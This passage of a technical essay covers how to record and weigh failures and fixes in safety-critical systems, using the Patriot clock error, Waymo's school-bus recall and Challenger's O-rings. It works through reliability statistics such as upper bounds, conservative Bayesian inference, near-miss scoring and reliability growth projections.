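On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit, was protecting the air base there but never engaged the missile. The Army had known for two weeks about a fault in the Patriot's software and had already written a correction. The software was entirely programmed, so its fault differs from those of a learned system, but much of what went wrong with the correction could happen with either kind.

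GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the system's clock. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time to work out where to look for it next, an area called the range gate. If the radar found nothing there, the computer did not treat the object as a Scud.

The clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, much as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit register cut them short. The resulting error was about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick of the clock, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. Eight hours contain 288,000 ticks and 100 hours contain 3.6 million, so the error grew steadily until someone restarted the system. GAO gives these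 figures:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot's clock error mattered because an earlier software change was incomplete, according to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are wrong by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. When the Army adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles for the war, programmers added a more accurate way of converting the clock's time, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole clock error in the answer.

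An incomplete improvement had therefore made a harmless inaccuracy dangerous. A short test on a newly started system would hardly have shown the problem, because the shift after an hour was only 7 metres. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems with long running times.

The first warning came from Israel, whose commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software in Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Project Office officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, the limit was 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials assumed that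 nobody ran a battery for that long, so they did not use the data to work out this limit.

They wrote a correction quickly and released it on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office messaged users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way, but it did not specify how long was too long. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February, so its crew had apparently not restarted the system since that message.

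Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. If ordered to restart every 8 hours, the battery would have lost less than five minutes a day and kept the shift below 55 metres. An instruction is the weakest type of correction in the standard's ranking, but this one would have been available two weeks before the attack. It needed to specify a number of hours, because a crew waiting for an attack has good reason to keep its equipment on, and the words "very long" gave it no reason to think that a fourth day was different from the first.

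The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the soldiers died. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) adds that the tapes left the United States on 23 February, a week after the release, and did not have the highest delivery priority. They were in Saudi Arabia by 24 February, according to Army documents described in *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991). If those dates are right, most of the delay came before the tapes entered the war zone.

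The corrected software would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it would not necessarily have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

For nine days before the attack, a central record could have listed this fault as corrected because the corrected software existed in Alabama, but Alpha Battery at Dhahran was still running the faulty version. An operating record should therefore count a correction for each unit only from the date that unit installs it. The record needs to list every unit and the version it is running, and any unit that can't get the update soon needs an interim limit on its use or an order to stop. A supplier can update a chatbot on its own servers for all users at once, but drones in the field or computers on a classified network may go without an update for as long as Alpha Battery did.

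### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so. Their driving software combines trained models with programmed rules. The problem again began with a change intended as an improvement.

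Waymo explains the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software had a feature to stop cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, dated 20 August and in wide use by mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. The problem came from combining the feature with the new predictions, so a test of the predictions alone could easily have missed it.

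In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a school bus's stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring but recognised its significance only later. In Atlanta that month, a Waymo car drove around a bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar earlier incidents were very likely, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

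In October Waymo's engineers noticed that these events had become more frequent and identified the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritised staying still for a school bus with flashing lights over keeping out of its way. Waymo reports that the correction passed validation first, but its recall report does not describe the tests or state whether engineers retrained a model or changed a rule.

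On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 violations. Five had happened after the company told the district that it had updated the software, according to The Washington Times' *Waymo recalling software self driving cars amid federal probe* (2025). The update had reached the last cars only three days before the letter, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old version, which makes them weaker evidence against the correction. A record of which version each car had on each day would show how many did.

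The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

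The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but changed none of them, since they all had the update already. It was useful because it put the defect and the remedy on the public record, where others could compare them with what happened next. By mid-January Austin's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

One of the later cases shows how a hazard can remain after its first known cause is corrected. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can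 advise the car from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

The November correction may have worked as Waymo intended here, because nothing in the account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. This time the safeguard failed. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and an investigator would want to know what the assistant could see, for how long, and whether other assistants would have given the same answer. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met the Austin district in December to review data on different light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was a problem too. If engineers build new test variants only around the cause they have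 diagnosed, they will miss such cases. The tests should cover every way a car might pass a stopped bus, including a wrong answer from a person.

Suspending service at school times would have prevented the event of 12 January, which happened at about 7:55 a.m. The argument against a suspension is that passengers would have travelled in other cars, whose drivers also break the law. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's chief safety officer told reporters that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes him as saying that they safely handle thousands of encounters a week. That may be true, and it would suggest that the overall risk was low, but the district was asking whether this correction had worked. Waymo accepted limits on flooded roads and freeways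 while it worked on those faults. I think a temporary limit at school times would also have been reasonable, at least until the cars had completed a period of monitored use.

On 9 November 2026, almost a year after the correction, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA closed its original investigation the same week, as Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports, but in FRACAS terms the new investigation reopens the item.

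Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and far fewer school buses run in the summer. The first event, in September 2025, led to no citation, and only Waymo's own monitoring revealed it. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the number of stopped school buses the cars have met since March, the number they passed illegally, and the software version and any remote assistant's answer in each case. Until NHTSA has this information, an official deciding whether to admit Waymo to another city should treat the defect as corrected but still under observation.

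## Weighing failures, near misses and fixes in numbers

Suppose Waymo's cars had met 3,000 stopped school buses since March 2026 and passed none illegally. NHTSA could then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses. If the cars had met only 300, NHTSA could conclude only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Officials can make similar calculations for failures, near misses and corrections, but each depends on assumptions that often fail for learned systems.

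### Rates and upper bounds

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. With no failures yet, this estimate is zero, which few people would believe of a new system. Assessors therefore also calculate an upper bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record.

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. If a system produces μ events on average over some period, the chance of seeing none is e^−μ. This chance falls to 5% when μ reaches 3.00, so dividing 3.00 by the exposure gives the 95% upper bound on the rate when no events have occurred. After one event, the calculation uses the chance of seeing none or one, e^−μ × (1 + μ), which falls to 5% when μ reaches 4.74. The same method gives the later rows.

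| Events seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Simple estimate for 1,000 hours (per hour) | Upper bound for 1,000 hours (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ exposure | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ exposure | 0.0010 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ exposure | 0.0020 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ exposure | 0.0030 | 0.0078 |

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without an event could therefore have a true rate of 3 events per 1,000 hours. The first event raises the bound by 58%, so the system needs 58% more exposure to bring it back down. The earlier figure of nearly 6% for the retrained camera came from the same formula, since 3 divided by 50 vehicles is 0.06.

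Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" here means a record this good would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To claim that, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts from a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible rates before testing, and updates it with the results.

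### What a failure costs in evidence

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied when to stop testing the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Programmers wrote that software by hand, but the statistics use only the numbers of successes and failures, so they apply equally to a learned system that stays fixed during the test.

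The utility wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which the reactor has to shut down. Software that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999^n chance of handling n demands without a failure, and this drops to 1% at 4,603 demands. If one failure occurs, showing the same thing takes 6,636 demands, or 44% more.

In practice, a regulator would not license software with a known fault, so the utility would have to correct the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright point out that this ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it looks. Software that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the test on any one attempt, but a nearly 10% chance of passing at least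 once in ten attempts, even if nobody improves it between them.

Littlewood and Wright suggest keeping one running total instead. The table gives the number of demands needed for two versions of the requirement. Both use a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, so the figures in the first column are one demand lower than those above.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed |
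|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first requirement, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the repaired version must handle only another 2,033, less than half as many as in the first test.

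The second requirement is stricter and concerns whether the system will work over some future period, which is what the operator most wants to know. After 4,602 clean demands, the chance that the next 46 succeed is 4,603/4,649, or 99%. (Littlewood and Wright chose 46 so that both columns would start at the same number.) After one failure, the chance is roughly the square of such a fraction, so the total number of demands across both tests has to double to keep it at 99%. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the second test needs 4,627 demands, slightly more than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer this requirement for safety-critical systems because a failed test always makes the next one longer.

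Neither version gives any credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the corrected fault contributed to the failure rate. The little evidence they had suggested that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. They also acknowledge that their rules don't allow for a repair that makes the software worse, which is a serious gap for retrained models. For example, a running total that included the old camera's successes in dry weather would have hidden the damage that retraining did there.

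### What prior knowledge adds

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers worked and how similar systems have performed. But they can rarely defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others have developed a method for such cases called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000". They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and report the result from the least favourable one.

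Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that include failures. The table applies their formula to an invented case in which the assessor wants 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The case also assumes that no such system could fail on fewer than 1 in a million demands.

| What the assessor believes before testing | Demands needed with no failures | Total demands needed with one failure |
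|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ordinary upper bound) | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 50% sure that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 | 3,270 | 9,860 |
| 90% sure that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 | 830 | 7,660 |

Strong prior confidence shortens the test by almost three quarters if the system doesn't fail. But if it fails once, the confident assessor needs nine times as many demands as before, and more than an assessor who started with no beliefs. Under the least favourable prior, a good system almost never fails, so a single failure is strong evidence that the system isn't good. A developer who used favourable prior evidence to shorten the test should therefore expect a much longer one after a failure.

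Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied this kind of reasoning to Littlewood and Wright's stricter requirement. They replaced the complete prior with probabilities for three broad ranges of failure probability. With one choice of ranges, the failure-free test required grew from 4,602 demands to 46,861, and the total required after one failure grew from 9,229 to 52,320. With some cruder ranges, no number of successes could make up for a single failure, because the assessor's beliefs were too vague to rule out that the system falls short of the requirement.

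### The limits of testing

Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, dealt with systems that must be extremely reliable. Zhao and colleagues summarise the difficulty, which is that some failure rates are so low that nobody could run a system long enough to demonstrate them by testing alone.

A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flying hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one fatal event per 10 billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025 and would need nearly 290 years at that pace. With the strongest kind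 of prior confidence in the table above, they would need about 80 years, provided no fatal event occurred.

Designers can avoid the problem by relying less on any one part. The reactor software needed to achieve only 1 failure in 1,000 demands because the plant had other protection, including a simple secondary system without software. Zhao and colleagues observe that driverless cars often have comparable safety subsystems, which might only bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to build these without machine learning and check them by conventional methods. If a machine-learning driving system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 situations and its safety subsystem misses 1 such error in 1,000, both fail together once in 10 million situations. Testers can demonstrate the first two figures separately, but the third is correct only if the two systems fail independently.

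### Scoring near misses

Serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about a system within a reasonable time. Near misses are more common, but it is hard to decide how much each one should count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with this problem since 1979, when it set up a programme to examine "precursors", events at nuclear plants that could have led to severe reactor core damage if other things had also gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, although a review group had recommended it the year before.

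The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how analysts assign each event a probability. If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the chance that it would have ended in core damage. They take a risk model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed during the event as failed, and give the remaining safeguards their usual chances of failing. If equipment was out of order but nothing happened that could have started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's precursors from 2024 include an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, caused by a failed gasket. The NRC lists the precursor's duration as 195 days.

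An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. The NRC once had a strategic goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, which allowed it to measure safety even in years without an accident. The scores also reduce the number of events that need close attention. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that, of 63,005 events and conditions assessed for 1969 to 2005, only 262 met the lower threshold and 26 the higher one.

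The same scoring applies to the near misses with the vehicle camera. The false alarm for the ambulance has already happened, so its probability is 1. If 2 of the 20 guards in the investigators' test failed to recognise the ambulance, the chance that a guard lowers the barrier is about 0.1. Suppose one lowered barrier in five delays an ambulance long enough to harm the patient. The score is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02.

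If the base records 40 such near misses in 10,000 hours, the expected number of accidents is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8, even though none occurred. The chance of no accidents in 40 such events is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the clean record is due in good part to luck. The accident count alone gives an estimate of zero, with an upper bound of 3 per 10,000 hours. The near misses give an estimate of 0.8 per 10,000 hours, or about one accident every 12,500 hours.

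This estimate depends on the accuracy of the scores. With 20 guards in the test, the true chance of missing the ambulance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and the expected number of accidents from 0.1 to 2.5. Testing more guards would narrow the range more than waiting for further near misses. A count of near misses is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out the scores. If a weight sensor in the road reduced each score to 0.002, the same 40 near misses would imply 0.08 accidents, so this base would be safer than one with 10 near misses and no sensor.

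Nuclear analysts know a good deal about how often pumps and generators fail, but much less is known about the people who check an AI system's output. An analyst scoring the near miss with the Chinese ship would need to know how often officials re-examine the underlying intelligence before a boarding, and there may be no record of that. A range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, would show this uncertainty better than a single number. The scores also leave out any route to an accident that isn't in the risk model. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the NRC's programme has focused on the risk from all plants together. A defence department could likewise ease the shortage of data by combining near misses from every base that uses the same version of an AI model.

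### Projecting the effect of fixes

A decision-maker who sees ten past failures and a list of corrections will want to know the failure rate after the corrections. Engineers call an estimate of that rate a reliability growth projection. The Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), better known as MIL-HDBK-189C, gives non-binding guidance on the subject. The calculation below follows a widely used model by the statistician Larry Crow, which requires sorting failures into "modes", or distinct ways of failing. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* defines A modes as those that management decides not to fix and B modes as those that receive a corrective action.

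Suppose a system fails 10 times in a 1,000-hour test, a rate of 0.010 failures per hour. Two of the failures are in modes that engineers will not correct. The other eight fall into five modes, all of which engineers correct after the test. They estimate a fix effectiveness of 0.7, meaning that each correction removes 70% of its mode's failure rate.

Adding 0.002 for the uncorrected failures to 30% of 0.008 for the corrected ones gives a projection of 0.0044, which is too low because it applies the corrections to failure modes that nobody has discovered yet. On average, the eight failures reflect the combined rate of all correctable modes, including those that did not appear in the test. Undiscovered modes add no failures to the count, but the modes that did appear tend to have failed more often in the test than they would on average, and the two effects balance out.

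The next step is to estimate how much of the 0.008 comes from undiscovered modes. In a typical test, new modes appear quickly at first and then more slowly. Crow's model assumes that the number of modes found after t hours is proportional to t^β, where β is the growth parameter. If β is 0.6, the rate of new modes at the end of the test is 60% of the average rate over the whole test. The average is 5 modes in 1,000 hours, so the final rate is 0.6 × 0.005, or 0.003 per hour. This is also the combined failure rate of the undiscovered modes, because a mode is discovered when it first causes a failure.

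The projection has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected failures | 2 ÷ 1,000 | 0.0020 |
| Unremoved part of the corrected failures | 0.3 × 8 ÷ 1,000 | 0.0024 |
| Addition for modes not yet seen | 0.7 × 0.003 | 0.0021 |
| Total | | 0.0065 |

The last part uses only 70% of the 0.003 because the line above it already contains the other 30%. A second calculation gives the same answer. The five known modes account for 0.008 − 0.003 = 0.005 of the failure rate. The corrections remove 70% of this, or 0.0035, which reduces the rate from 0.010 to 0.0065.

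Even perfect corrections would leave a rate of 0.005, half the original. The rate would fall to 0.002 only if the test had also revealed every correctable mode. ReliaWiki likewise says that fixes delayed until after a test can generally reduce only the part of the failure rate that testers have seen.

Fix effectiveness is the least certain input because engineers usually have to estimate it before the corrected system has run for long. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the projected rate would be 0.0085. The tests described in "Correcting the fault and checking the correction" can replace some of this guesswork. The measured effectiveness was 0.9 when retraining cut the camera's errors from 40 to 4 in 100 fresh photographs, but less than 0.2 when it cut them only to 33. Effectiveness is zero for a unit that hasn't installed the correction, such as Alpha Battery at Dhahran.

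Retraining can also violate the model's assumption that fixing one failure mode doesn't affect the others. Applying a fix effectiveness of 0.67 to the camera's 150 errors in rain and leaving the 45 dry-weather errors unchanged would have predicted about 95 errors over the next six months, but the retrained camera is expected to make 185. A projection for a retrained system should therefore include any new errors found in the regression test.

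Projections are more useful for planning than for approval. Zhao and colleagues consider it valuable for planning to extrapolate trends in "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from an automated car, but they argue against basing safety decisions directly on the results. A programme manager could use the projected rate of 0.0065 failures per hour to decide whether another round of corrections is worthwhile. An approving official should also want results from the corrected system. About 460 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0065, though a system whose true rate is exactly 0.0065 has only a 5% chance of lasting that long.

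### Carrying evidence to a new version or place

Starting a new version with an empty record would waste what people learned from the old one, but carrying over the full record would assume that nothing important has changed. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much the old record can count when the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse than the old.

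Suppose the old version is known to fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the most cautious claim before any testing is still 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is only 90% certain, the expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 1 in 10, because the assessor can't rule out a new version that always fails. A single successful test would rule that out, but ruling out a version that fails on 1 demand in 100 would take many more. The old record can therefore reduce the amount of testing the new version needs, but can't replace it.

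Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who reuses the old version's prior as a cautious choice for the new version can get an optimistic result, even when sure that the new version is better. This is because an improvement can make a fault harder to detect. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the old version was perfect and a 10% chance that it failed half the time. With that prior, 100 successful tests would make the assessor almost certain that the new version is perfect, since software that fails half the time could hardly pass them all. But the improvement might have turned the bad case into software that fails on 1 demand in 100. Such software would pass all 100 tests 37% of the time, so after 100 successes there would still be a 4% chance that the new version is faulty.

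For a learned system, the assessor also has to make the "no worse" claim separately for each set of conditions, because it might be true of the retrained camera at a rainy base and false at a desert one.

A change of place or season raises the same problem even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven in a city for a winter and is about to start a summer there. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter traffic but 9% of the summer traffic, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations in each season. They want to support the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations in summer.

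After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor's cautious confidence in the claim is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to about 90%, so they are worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add less and less, because the assessor's limited confidence in the comparison between the seasons limits how high the result can go. The argument also goes from harder conditions to easier ones, and it would be much weaker for a car that had driven only in summer. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for future work, so this ratio shouldn't be applied to a retrained model.

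Another approach is to expand use as evidence of safety accumulates, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small fleet, and its record of safe operation supports a cautious prediction of safety for a limited period. If that period passes safely, the prediction becomes stronger and the operator can expand the fleet. This suits the interim and time-limited approvals in Hegseth's counter-drone memo, provided that each expansion depends on the record and someone checks how much of the record still applies to each new version.

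### When the numbers mislead

Under-reporting makes a system look safer than it is. If people report half of all incidents, the true rate is on average twice the reported one. The upper bound also doubles, from 0.0047 to 0.0095 per hour for one reported incident in 1,000 hours. The reporting rate is uncertain, but comparing near misses with accidents provides a rough check. If the base's 40 reported near misses were only a quarter of the true number, the expected number of accidents would be 3.2, and the chance of having had none would be only about 4%. An official would then have reason to doubt either the assumed reporting rate or the score of 0.02.

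A complete count of failures can also mislead if it doesn't record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to the kind of classifiers that machine learning produces. Its example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative).

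The distinction between missed dangers and false alarms can affect how much evidence is required, but only once the monitor has failed. In one calculation, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs roughly another 10 trillion correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as one who knows only that a failure occurred. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions is enough. A good monitor might fail almost entirely through false alarms, in which case a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure can't take this into account.

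The reliability targets in this example are illustrative and extremely strict, so the factor of a thousand will not apply everywhere. The advice on incomplete records is easier to apply elsewhere. When a record omits the failure types, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible combination and keep the lowest confidence. With two failures, the possible combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

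The formulas treat each hour or decision as a separate trial, so they can mislead when failures are dependent. Suppose 100 drones with the same model each fly for 100 hours over the same desert in the same clear week. Together they log 10,000 hours, but the model has repeatedly met much the same situation. A bound of 3 ÷ 10,000 would be far too low for a month that includes dust storms. Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long test.

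Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate that if the assessor has even slight doubts about independence, cautious confidence in the system first rises as the clean record grows, then falls towards zero. Failures might come in clusters separated by long quiet periods, so an extremely long clean run could mean only that the next cluster hasn't arrived. Testing for longer in the same conditions does little to resolve this doubt, but testing in varied conditions might reveal a cluster.

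An enemy undermines the calculations more thoroughly by choosing the situations the system meets. Suppose none of the 50,000 vehicles on the base's road carried a pattern that makes the camera label an armoured vehicle as a lorry. A clean record would put the rate of such errors below 6 in 100,000, which is a fair estimate for ordinary traffic. Once an enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every vehicle, the error rate for those vehicles could approach 100%, even though the camera hasn't changed. More hours of ordinary use wouldn't have given any warning. To cover this risk, the record needs to include results from people who tried to fool the system, along with how long they had, what they knew about the model and how often they succeeded.

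## Why a failure still counts when the system keeps working

The formulas for estimating a failure rate count every failure, however many successes follow it. People who run systems are often tempted to leave one out. If a system failed last month and has worked every day since, its recent record can seem like a good reason to do nothing more.

### What later successes show

Suppose the camera mislabels an ambulance on Monday and labels every vehicle correctly for the rest of the week. The correct labels are good news, but they support less than the base commander might hope:

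1. They show that the error doesn't happen every time.
2. They don't show that the cause is gone. The camera mislabelled 15% of large, pale vehicles that came in rain with their headlights on. If ten more arrive that week, there is a 20% chance (0.85^10) that the camera labels all ten correctly with its fault unchanged. If the week is dry, the labels don't test the fault at all.
3. They don't show that the next error will be harmless. On Monday a guard looked out and recognised the ambulance. Correct labels on other vehicles are no test of the guard.
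4. They don't show that the next use will resemble this one. A dry week on this road is weak evidence about a port in winter.

The week's traffic therefore belongs in the operating record as exposure. If the camera made one error in its first 1,000 vehicles and none in the next 1,000, its estimated error rate falls by half, to 1 in 2,000. That lower estimate already accounts for the later successes, so an official who also deletes the error because the camera has worked since then is counting them twice. Deleting the error would lower the 95% upper bound on the error rate by a further 37%.

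### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The fault was in hardware, so the case is useful here only for how people treated earlier warnings.

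Engineers had found heat damage on O-rings from 7 of the 24 shuttle launches before Challenger's last flight. From December 1982 NASA rated the O-rings "Criticality 1", meaning they had no real backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle. One flight in 1985 returned with erosion on a second ring, which indicated that the first had failed. The Rogers Commission records that NASA imposed a launch constraint that July. The manager of the booster project then regularly waived it, and the shuttles continued to return safely until Challenger was lost.

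The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the seals, but when damage first appeared, engineers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. After the shuttle returned safely, they began to expect some damage and judged the next case against that lower standard. Vaughan found that most of the people involved were following NASA's rules, which made the change hard for them to notice.

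Erosion had once gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and NASA staff had described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He saw the erosion as a sign that something was wrong and thought nobody could infer safety from it.

The damage was also related to temperature. Challenger's launch took place at 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than any before it. The commission compared the earlier launches by temperature, in findings that the Los Angeles Times (1986) printed:

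| Temperature at launch | Launches | Launches with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 61°F (16°C) | 3 | 3 |
| 61°F or above | 21 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be 35 in 2,024, or less than 2%. The Rogers Commission plotted the damaged flights alone and then all the flights together. The effect of cold is hard to see in the first plot, because four of the seven damaged flights took off in warmer weather, but it is obvious in the second.

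The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA challenged their reasoning. One flight at 75°F (24°C) had also leaked gas past an O-ring seal, which seemed to undermine the link with cold, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's senior managers then reversed the advice. According to WJXT's *It's been 39 years since the Challenger launch disaster* (2025), the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the recent O-ring problems. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a chart of all the flights would probably have changed the decision, but Aerossurance cautions that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place by then.

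### The Boeing 737 MAX

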